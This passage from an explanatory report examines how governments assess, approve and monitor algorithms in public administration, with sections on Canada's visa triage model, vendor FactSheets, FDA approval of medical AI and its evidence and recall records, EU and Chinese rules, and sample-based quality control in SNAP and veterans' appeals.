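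The Secretariat had also created too much paperwork for itself. The directive originally required a review every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues complained that their team was almost always reviewing the directive, which left less time to help departments follow it. The amendments lengthened the interval between reviews to two years.

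### A visa system and the people waiting for it

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications from abroad into tiers by complexity. The model also automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on every application, and the department does not tell them the rules the model uses.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official account of this system with what applicants wrote online. The researchers took the official account from the department's impact assessment and an outside review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, the earliest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. The researchers closely read the three topics specifically about temporary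 visas, which made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

They found three mismatches:

- **Understanding the decision.** The outside reviewers praised the model as transparent because it is a decision tree, a series of simple branching rules that a specialist can follow. Applicants could not see those rules, so they tried to work out from each other's refusals how much money or proof of family ties was enough. One person described a friend who had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and received a refusal citing insufficient funds.
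- **Nationality.** The official documents describe one procedure for everybody. Applicants asked each other whether their passport, an earlier American visa or the office handling their case would make a difference.
- **Waiting.** The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and its overall impact as moderate. Applicants described delays that threatened job offers and family plans. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

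The last mismatch is a good example of what Metcalf and colleagues warn about. If the assessors count only the refusal, the harm looks reversible because the department can change its decision, but the woman's parents will still have missed the month in which their grandchild was born.

The study is weaker as evidence about the algorithm. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and those with a problem have more reason to post. None of them could tell how the model had sorted their application. Officers make all the refusals, so a baffling refusal letter might have been no clearer without the model. The model may have shortened the average wait, although Das and colleagues note that routine applicants benefit most from faster processing. The posts show which effects the applicants cared about, and the department could have asked about those before launch.

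The official documents were also less useful to outsiders than their length suggests. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The department reported that it had tested for bias, analysed effects on different groups and kept records of when officers overrode the system, but it had not published many of these materials. A lawyer reading the assessment could not learn what the bias test had found.

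### What vendors tell public buyers

An agency that buys its software may not know the answers to an assessment's questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies one attempt to get those answers from vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how a product works, what data its developers used and how well it performs. Vendors fill it in voluntarily, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

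The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in the vendor's own tests, with no description of the test cases.

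One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. An agency that accepted this answer would rely on its own staff to catch errors that the vendor had not measured.

The interviews help explain the vague answers. Vendors saw the form partly as an advertisement, since it might be a buyer's first sight of their product. They also feared competitors would read anything they disclosed, in the registry or through public records requests. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Agencies didn't always want the detail. One official said they did not care how the program worked, only whether it solved the problem.

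The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vendor can pass with answers that tell a buyer very little. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the forms to start a conversation, then judge quality through audits, pilots or their own tests. Their study covered voluntary, mostly public forms. Buyers might get better answers by making confidential test results a condition of the contract, but the study did not test that.

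In Canada, where staff give an unknown risk the lowest score, a vendor's silence could even lower a system's rating.

### Lessons from environmental assessment

The history of environmental assessment suggests that court review helps give an assessment some force, though courts have mostly enforced procedure. The US law of 1970 included ambitious environmental goals, but in 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling that environmental concerns should carry decisive weight, and held that the law's demands were essentially procedural. Selbst thinks Americans have regarded impact assessments as procedural ever since. He would therefore write any required results clearly into the law, so that a judge could enforce them without having to interpret a vague goal.

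The cost of a full assessment can also give developers a reason to reduce damage early, because they may be able to do a much shorter study if they adopt measures that regulators have accepted before. Canada's score reduction offers a similar reward, but the incentive works well only if somebody checks that the safeguards are real.

Public comment has a mixed record. Selbst notes that one round of comments doesn't let people and developers work through a problem together, and that community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to take part. He cites a review by social impact assessment specialists, who found that participation often led to small improvements at best and at worst only made a project look legitimate. Communities facing several projects at once also grew tired of being consulted. Funding independent advice might help fill the gaps in knowledge, but it would not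 give residents power over the decision.

Metcalf and colleagues note that environmental assessments involve biologists, chemists, archaeologists and others, and that using more methods lets assessors find more kinds of effect. Consultants often supply this expertise. Selbst warns that if consultants also assess algorithms, those who depend on the industry for work may want to be known as friendly to it. Canada's outside reviewers face a milder form of this conflict when the department pays them.

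Even expert assessments can be wrong, which is a reason to keep measuring after approval. Metcalf and colleagues point out that risk assessments helped set limits on lead exposure that scientists later found were too high to be safe for children.

Environmental assessment is hard to judge by the number of projects it stopped. The count would leave out projects whose developers moved a road or chose a cleaner process early to avoid a full study. It would also include projects that failed for other reasons, such as losing their funding during a long study.

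### Has an assessment changed or stopped an algorithm?

The Canadian visa study does not attribute any change in the system to its impact assessment. The outside reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept its decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. That choice was defensible, and it shows that officials considered the review.

Canada's published record could easily omit cases where an assessment worked, because departments are only required to publish the final version of the questionnaire. If a team discovers a serious risk at the design stage and fixes it, readers see a safer system with no sign of what changed. If the team abandons the project, the department may publish nothing. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that assessments never change anything, but it also leaves the government with none to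 cite when it defends the policy.

There is better evidence that outside tests can change a product. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and her colleagues tested commercial facial-analysis systems and published results showing that the systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. About a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared those companies' systems with others the project had not tested. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the systems from the companies in the first test were now significantly less biased than the others.

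Those companies' customers could go elsewhere, but someone claiming unemployment benefit can't choose a different agency. Amsterdam, where an official cancelled Smart Check because of the results of a pilot, is a closer comparison. Canada's directive could produce more evidence of this kind if departments had to publish their test results and both the design-stage and final questionnaires, even for projects they dropped.

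## Could algorithms need approval before use, as medicines do?

A Canadian department can launch an algorithm below the highest impact level with approval only from its own officials. But an American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, has examined the evidence and authorised the drug. Since 2017, several writers have proposed extending this kind of rule, known as pre-market approval, to algorithms. The FDA already reviews AI for medical use, so its record is a useful test of the idea.

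### How drug approval works

A company that has tested a drug in the laboratory and on animals asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. The company usually starts with a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then tests the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. The last trials before approval compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random.

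The company and the FDA agree in advance on an end point, the outcome that will count as success. For a cancer drug, this might be survival or a shrinking tumour, which doctors can measure sooner but which doesn't guarantee that anyone lives longer. The company then applies to have the drug approved for a defined use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. FDA staff weigh the benefits of that use against the harms and can reject the application.

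Once a drug is on sale, doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and the FDA searches health records for patterns. The agency has less power at that stage than before approval, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists.

Congress built this system in response to disasters. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) describes how a Tennessee company made a children's medicine in 1937 by mixing an antibacterial drug with a sweet, poisonous liquid. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe.

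In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA held up the application for a year, apparently because the company's claims did not match the results of even basic animal tests. During that year, doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where doctors could use it experimentally. Congress then tightened the rules on drug trials and required proof that a drug works.

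FDA staff had not predicted the birth defects. They asked for evidence that the company didn't have, and while they waited, evidence arrived from countries that had allowed the drug to be sold. A regulator of algorithms might also benefit from delay, but only if someone elsewhere used the algorithm first and recorded what happened.

### Why a veto produces evidence

A drug trial is expensive and may show that the drug is useless, so a company that can sell the drug without a trial has a reason not to run one. If a regulator can block the sale, the company has to run the trial to earn anything from the drug. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

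Fines give a weaker incentive than pre-market approval, because a large technology company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Voluntary disclosure gives an even weaker one. More than half the vendors' forms that Kuehnert and colleagues scored gave no performance results, and the vendors risked little by leaving them out. Under pre-market approval, they could not have sold their products without those results.

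A veto over launching an algorithm could have a similar effect on a public agency. The agency doesn't sell the algorithm, but it wants to launch it, often to clear a backlog or save money.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

Tutt proposed a new federal agency that would set standards for algorithms, require companies to disclose how their algorithms work, and decide whether anyone could use the most dangerous ones. He thinks lawsuits would come too late, because it is hard to trace a harm to an algorithm and then to the person responsible. He also prefers a single agency to separate regulators for cars, drones and finance, since the same model could be used in all three and few people have the expertise to assess it.

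The agency might sort algorithms into five types:

| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not entirely fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Matches or exceeds human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

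Most algorithms would escape scrutiny, because the agency would concentrate on the most opaque, complex and dangerous types. This focus is poorly suited to government, where simple software can also do serious harm. Michigan's unemployment software applied fixed rules, so it would be Type 0, yet it falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. A scale for public agencies would have to start with how a wrong decision affects a person and how many people it could affect, as Canada's questionnaire is meant to do.

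The approvals Tutt proposes could come with conditions. The agency might allow a driving algorithm only on highways, for example, and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere. He also suggests performance standards, such as requiring 95% confidence that a self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on American roads in 2012.

That would take a great deal of testing. If a test produces no failures at all, the number of miles or cases needed for 95% confidence is approximately

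*n* = 3 ÷ *r*,

where *r* is the highest failure rate that the regulator will accept. For Tutt's car, *n* is about 265 million miles without a single fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 years.

Benefit decisions are much easier to test, because mistakes are more common than fatal crashes. To show that software wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of eligible people, an agency could run it on 300 past claims from people known to be eligible. If it refused none of them, it would pass. But software that wrongly refuses only 0.5% of eligible people would have just a 22% chance of passing. A fairer test would use more claims and allow a few errors, and the regulator would need a similar number of claims from each group it wanted to protect.

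### What should the regulator approve?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies lessons from the FDA to foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt into many products. The institute values the FDA's involvement from early design until after a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute is more doubtful about approving foundation models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance, let alone test them. It thinks the FDA's approach transfers best to a finished application with a particular purpose, but would still require the underlying model's developers to document their training data.

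Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are similarly cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that depends partly or wholly on experiments the law requires. They think it would fit the most advanced AI models badly if governments simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, the risks may spread from one system to others, and many different companies share the work of building and running a model.

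These problems are smaller for software that decides claims for a single benefit. Its purpose is narrow, the main harms are familiar (wrongful refusals, false accusations and delays), and the agency can often find the right answers in old case files. Carpenter and Ezell's argument is therefore a reason for governments to require approval for particular uses and to regulate the underlying general-purpose model in other ways.

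### What the FDA asks of medical AI

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Many of the devices are software alone, most help radiologists with medical images, and none uses generative AI.

Very few of these devices went through anything like drug approval. The usual route, called 510(k), requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) took this route. The FDA requires full approval, with clinical evidence, only for high-risk devices.

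The older device may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older one. Suppose a device that reads scans finds 90% of tumours, and the regulator accepts each new product if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below that of the previous one. After five generations, the newest product could find only 80%, even though each one passed its comparison. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that risk can build up in this way. They also cite research showing that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI.

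Lin and colleagues searched the FDA's public summaries for evidence about each device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials. Both teams counted prospective evidence, meaning tests on new patients rather than old records.

| | Lin and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
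| Devices examined | 691, cleared by July 2023 | 1,357, cleared by December 2025 |
| Prospective evidence | 53 | 30 |
| Separate results for groups, such as by sex or age | 60 | 9 |
| Effects on patients' health | 3 | 3 |

These counts probably miss some evidence. A company may have given the FDA test results that the public summary leaves out, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the summary pages, so they would have missed trials without a link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a looser count in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and got a higher figure, finding some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. Some tools may not need a trial that measures patients' health. If software only measures the width of a blood vessel, comparing its results with expert measurements might be enough.

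Lin and colleagues found reporting on separate demographic groups for 19% of devices cleared since 2021, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. Such reporting is also uncommon in published research. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies of radiology products, and only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group.

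Even allowing for the undercounting, medical AI has far less trial evidence behind it than new drugs do. The same regulator can block both, so its veto power doesn't explain the difference. Devices are often less dangerous than drugs, which explains some of it. But companies also seem to produce little more evidence than the regulator demands. If a government required approval for welfare algorithms but accepted a vendor's statement that its product resembled one used in another state, it should expect similarly little evidence.

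### Software that a doctor can check

Some medical software doesn't need FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that since 2016, the law has excluded certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The software avoids institutional review partly because individuals can review its recommendations. This exemption makes sense if doctors catch the errors, but doctors who can check a recommendation may not check it well.

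Poor software can spread widely before anyone tests it independently. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of a sepsis warning model that more than half of US hospitals had adopted. The model, from the health-records company Epic, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

### Do devices with less evidence fail more often?

If clinical studies catch faults, companies should recall clinically tested devices less often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

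Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one, but the comparison became much less clear once the researchers accounted for other features. Devices whose records didn't say whether there was a study had an estimated recall rate 39% higher than devices with a study, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Software combined with equipment had more than four times the recall rate of software alone.

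Recalls are an imperfect measure of whether an algorithm works. Lin and colleagues' list includes one recall for low battery life and another for a handle that might crack. A model that works badly for older women may never be recalled if nobody has compared its results by age and sex. The recall studies give some reason to require clinical evidence, but they can't show how many wrong diagnoses this requirement would prevent.

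### Approving software that will change

The FDA normally evaluates a device as it exists at the time of review, and a significant change may require a new submission. This is inconvenient for developers who want to retrain a model regularly. A 2022 law therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

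Public agencies could use the same idea. A benefits office might get approval to retrain its model every three months on recent claims, as long as wrongful refusals stayed below 1% for every age group in a fixed test. If it wanted to add data from social media, it would have to apply again. Under Green's proposal, such a plan could spare the agency a new round of public comments after every small update.

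Few companies had such plans when the final guidance came out. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024.

Other recent changes have loosened the FDA's rules. The Congressional Research Service calls new guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support software somewhat deregulatory. The agency has also considered exempting several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Meanwhile, Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

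Generative AI is harder to fit into the system because the same product can answer many kinds of question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that uses doctors' training as a model. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, and its developer would then confirm in a clinical setting that it performed as intended. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

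### Europe's assessments and China's filings

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. This duty is subject to the same delay as Article 14. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the type of system determines who does the assessment:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Benefits, education, hiring, migration and most policing and court uses | The provider |
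| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow the EU's technical standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | An outside body |
| AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law specifies, often an outside body |

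A provider that assesses itself checks its documents and quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system. A regulator can investigate later and take a system off the market, but the provider doesn't need its approval before launch. For a welfare algorithm, the EU's procedure is therefore closer to Canada's questionnaire than to drug approval. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original one, much as in the FDA's change control plans.

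Since March 2022, China has required companies to file certain recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules cover algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and companies have ten working days after launching the service to file. They submit a self-assessment and some basic facts, and the regulator publishes part of this information. Because companies file after launch, the system works more like a register than a licence.

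Generative AI services for the Chinese public also need a security assessment, and in practice companies wait for the regulator's clearance before releasing a product. Much of the testing checks whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content, so the veto protects the government's interests as well as users'. Both sets of rules cover only services offered to the public, so neither would have stopped a ministry from using wage averaging to decide who had committed fraud.

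### Is an algorithm enough like a drug?

Although patients respond differently to the same drug, an algorithm's effects depend much more than a drug's on where it is used. The Public Safety Assessment's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. A regulator could have confirmed that the score predicted missed court dates without knowing whether a particular court would jail more people because of it.

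One solution is to approve each use in each place, but that could mean hundreds of reviews of the same product. A cheaper option would be for a national regulator to test the product once for accuracy and for differences between groups, and then require every agency to run a limited local trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise wants evaluators to consider the setting, the competence of the intended users and whether people can opt out of dealing with the system.

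Drug trials also depend on an agreed end point. Some public decisions have one. Michigan could re-examine its fraud findings, and Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm to children in Colorado. Other decisions have only a substitute, which may be a bad one. DWP's count of refused payments is a substitute, as tumour shrinkage is in a cancer trial, except that measuring a tumour doesn't depend on whether the doctor was right to treat it. For sentencing, people may never agree on an end point, and a regulator that approved an algorithm anyway would be making a political choice and presenting it as a technical one.

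Patients also have protections that people subject to algorithmic decisions often lack. A patient usually has a doctor who must act in her interest and can decline to prescribe a drug, and an insurer can refuse to pay for one that doesn't help. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) argues that companies should disclose more about medical algorithms so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them alongside the FDA. The AI Now Institute points out that buyers of AI often use it on people with less power than themselves. Someone claiming unemployment benefit can't decline the agency's software, and nobody at the agency has a doctor's duty to act in her interest. If the regulator makes a mistake, fewer people can correct it.

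### Delay, capture and small competitors

Critics of pre-market approval worry most that useful products will arrive late or never. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* makes this case against AI licensing in general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's aim of ensuring safety but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to good tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but the concern is legitimate. Some people will get a wrong decision because a better algorithm is still waiting for approval, and they are harder to identify than people hurt by a bad algorithm.

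In a hypothetical case, ten agencies each want to launch an algorithm. Nine of the algorithms would each prevent 200 wrong decisions a month. The tenth would cause 1,000 a month and, like Michigan's, would run for 22 months before anyone stopped it. If approval takes six months, the delay allows 10,800 wrong decisions (9 × 200 × 6), while blocking the tenth algorithm prevents 22,000 (1,000 × 22). If approval takes more than about 12 months, the delay does more harm than the bad algorithm would have done.

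This optimistically assumes that the regulator always recognises the bad algorithm. The result also depends on how quickly someone would have noticed the problem without approval. If monitoring had stopped the tenth algorithm after six months, that algorithm would have caused only 6,000 wrong decisions, and a six-month approval process would have done more harm than good. So the case for approval is strongest where errors would stay hidden for a long time or do irreversible damage, such as taking a child from her parents.

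Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they regulate. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry over how to use the money and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Staff may also hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. Tutt accepts that a powerful agency risks capture by industry but thinks the likelier alternative is confusion and inaction.

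Approval can also protect large companies from competition, because small vendors have to pay for the same tests out of much lower sales. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that could license powerful AI. They may have wanted safer products, but their companies could also afford the process more easily than most rivals could. In the public sector, governments could reduce this problem by paying for test data that any vendor can use, such as old benefit claims that experts have re-examined.

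### Who approves a system that an agency builds for itself?

The FDA's power over drugs begins when a company wants to market one. When a city's own staff write a model for its welfare office, as Amsterdam's developers did, the model is not marketed, so no such step would trigger a review. The AI Now Institute raises the same problem for private companies, asking whether a retailer such as Walmart enters the AI market when it develops a system for internal use.

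Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

The EU's AI Act covers these systems. A public authority that develops a high-risk system and puts it into use under its own name counts as the provider. For a benefits algorithm, this means the agency carries out the conformity assessment of its own work. The Act is stricter about some biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out.

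A law could require approval before an agency first uses an algorithm on real cases, whether the agency bought the software or wrote it. This would avoid the question of what counts as a market. The regulator would have to be independent of the agency and preferably of the ministry above it, which may be counting on the same savings as the agency. It would also need the power to obtain test data and refuse approval. An elected council could still decide, after seeing the regulator's test results, whether the city should screen welfare applicants at all.

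The number of reviews might be manageable. Canada's federal register has about 57 systems that are not for internal use. If each review took two months, the middle of the range Canada suggests for outside reviews, five teams could examine all of them in just under two years. Teams would also need to examine internal tools that influence decisions about the public, and re-examine systems that changed in ways their approved plans didn't cover.

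## Can checking a sample of decisions replace checking each one?

Even if a regulator approves a benefits algorithm, someone has to find out whether it works on real claims. Checking every decision is expensive, and reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Statistical quality control, which factories use to test their products, is an alternative. The agency draws a random sample of decisions, has specialists work out what each one should have been, and uses the results to estimate how often it gets decisions wrong. It can then look for the causes of the errors and change a rule, form or model.

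### Mashaw's case for managing accuracy

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued for checking samples of decisions in the 1970s, when officials made the decisions. In 1970 the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. But a hearing helps only those who know how to use it. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred people refused welfare, only two of whom knew enough about hearings to use one. Mashaw wanted agencies to look for their own errors instead of waiting for claimants to prove them.

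He set out the idea in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) then recommended that agencies continuously measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions. The figures should show which office was responsible for an error and whether the cause was bad judgement or poorly gathered evidence, since retraining an official won't fix an error caused by a missing question on the application form.

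Mashaw developed the argument in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about federal disability benefits. He thought good internal management would do more to make decisions fair than hearings and court review, which reached few of the cases. Greenberg (1984), a judge who heard disability appeals, called the book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy" in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*. He admitted that the appeal judges were inconsistent, with some reversing 10% of refusals and others 90%. He proposed publishing appeal decisions as binding precedents, so that one claimant's appeal could change how officials decided later cases.

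Quality control also costs money. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) estimated that an average disability claim was worth $30,000 and cost at most $500 to decide. On those figures, deciding one more claim in every hundred correctly would be worth $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration. But he doubted that all errors should count equally. Refusing someone who is severely disabled does far more harm than getting a borderline case wrong, so an agency should record how serious its errors are as well as how many.

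### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) makes a similar argument about algorithms. It considers several possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and finds that none justifies a general right. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, calibration means that predicted probabilities match outcomes, but Huq also expects the system to use sound data and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

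He objects to individual review partly because the people who ask for it may not be the people who need it. Writing in Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. Suppose an algorithm gives 50 students grades that are too low. Ten of them appeal, and so do 100 students whose low grades were correct. If the reviewer grants 80% of the justified appeals and 20% of the others, she corrects eight grades and changes 20 correct grades to wrong ones.

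The result could be the opposite if there were fewer unjustified appeals or a better reviewer, so it is a reason to measure appeals rather than abolish them. Huq also accepts that machines shouldn't make decisions that involve moral judgement. His alternative depends on measurement too, because a systemic error is rarely visible in a single case.

### How food assistance does it

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food, has a long-established system for this. According to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, it works as follows:

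1. Each month, every state selects a sample of households and reviews their cases. The states review about 50,000 cases a year in total.
2. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those cases again.
3. When a state finds an error, it pays the household what it is owed or recovers the excess.
4. Every June, USDA publishes an error rate for each state and for the country.

The first review is a fresh investigation. Federal rules require the reviewer to interview the household and verify its circumstances, because a caseworker's file can be consistent but wrong, as Michigan's files were.

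USDA (2026) put the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The rate does not measure fraud (USDA, 2025). States at or above 6% must submit a plan to fix the causes. Under a 2025 law, they will also have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Only ten states were below 6%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would have to pay at least $50 million if its rate reached 6%.

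That gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but also a reason to overlook them. *Veterans' Benefits* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a flawed sampling scheme in which regional offices did not choose claims at random and let the staff who had decided the claims check them for errors. USDA's second review makes it harder for states to overlook errors without being caught.

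The published error rate also covers only households that receive benefits. States check refusals in a separate sample, and the results don't affect what they owe. A state could therefore lower its error rate by demanding more documents, even if some eligible families failed to produce them and got nothing.

### How precise is a sample?

Suppose an agency checks 400 randomly chosen decisions and finds that 20 of them, or 5%, are wrong. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of cases checked, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is approximately:

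1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If 5% of a random sample of 400 decisions are wrong, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. A sample of that size is nearly as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000, so sampling is much cheaper than individual review in a large programme.

The same sample reveals very little about small groups. If a minority makes up 5% of cases, only about 20 of the 400 will come from it. Even if the agency wrongly decides 10% of that group's cases, the sample has a 12% chance of containing none of those errors.

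A stratified sample helps with this. The agency divides its cases into groups and draws a set number at random from each, taking more than a proportional share from the small group. The table assumes true error rates of 10% for the minority and 4.7% for everyone else:

| Minority cases checked | Other cases checked | Margin of error for the minority | Margin of error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 13 points | 2.1 points |
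| 100 | 300 | 5.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 200 | 4.2 points | 2.8 points |

If the agency checks 100 minority cases instead of 20, it learns much more about that group and loses little precision overall. It must then weight the results by each group's share of the caseload. Otherwise, the 200–200 sample would give an estimated overall error rate of 7.4% when the true rate is 5%. An agency could also divide cases by outcome and check extra refusals if wrongful refusals are the errors it most wants to avoid.

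Sampling error matters more when a fixed threshold triggers a penalty. The average state reviews about 1,000 SNAP cases a year. USDA's rate measures money rather than cases, but if it behaved like a simple share of cases, a 6% rate would be uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way. A state with a true rate of 6.5% would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the 6% threshold by luck. For the first year of charges, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, according to Grocery Dive. That choice would raise the chance to about 45%, but it also protects states with a true rate just under 6% from paying because of one unlucky sample. The association of state human services agencies warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly (APHSA, 2026).

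### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from US veterans who disagree with a decision about their benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff attorneys read these drafts and wrote to the judge about any legal error they found, so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

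Random selection created a natural experiment, because review was the only systematic difference between the reviewed and unreviewed drafts. If the attorneys were catching important errors, veterans should have appealed less often in the reviewed cases, and the courts should have overturned fewer of those decisions. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

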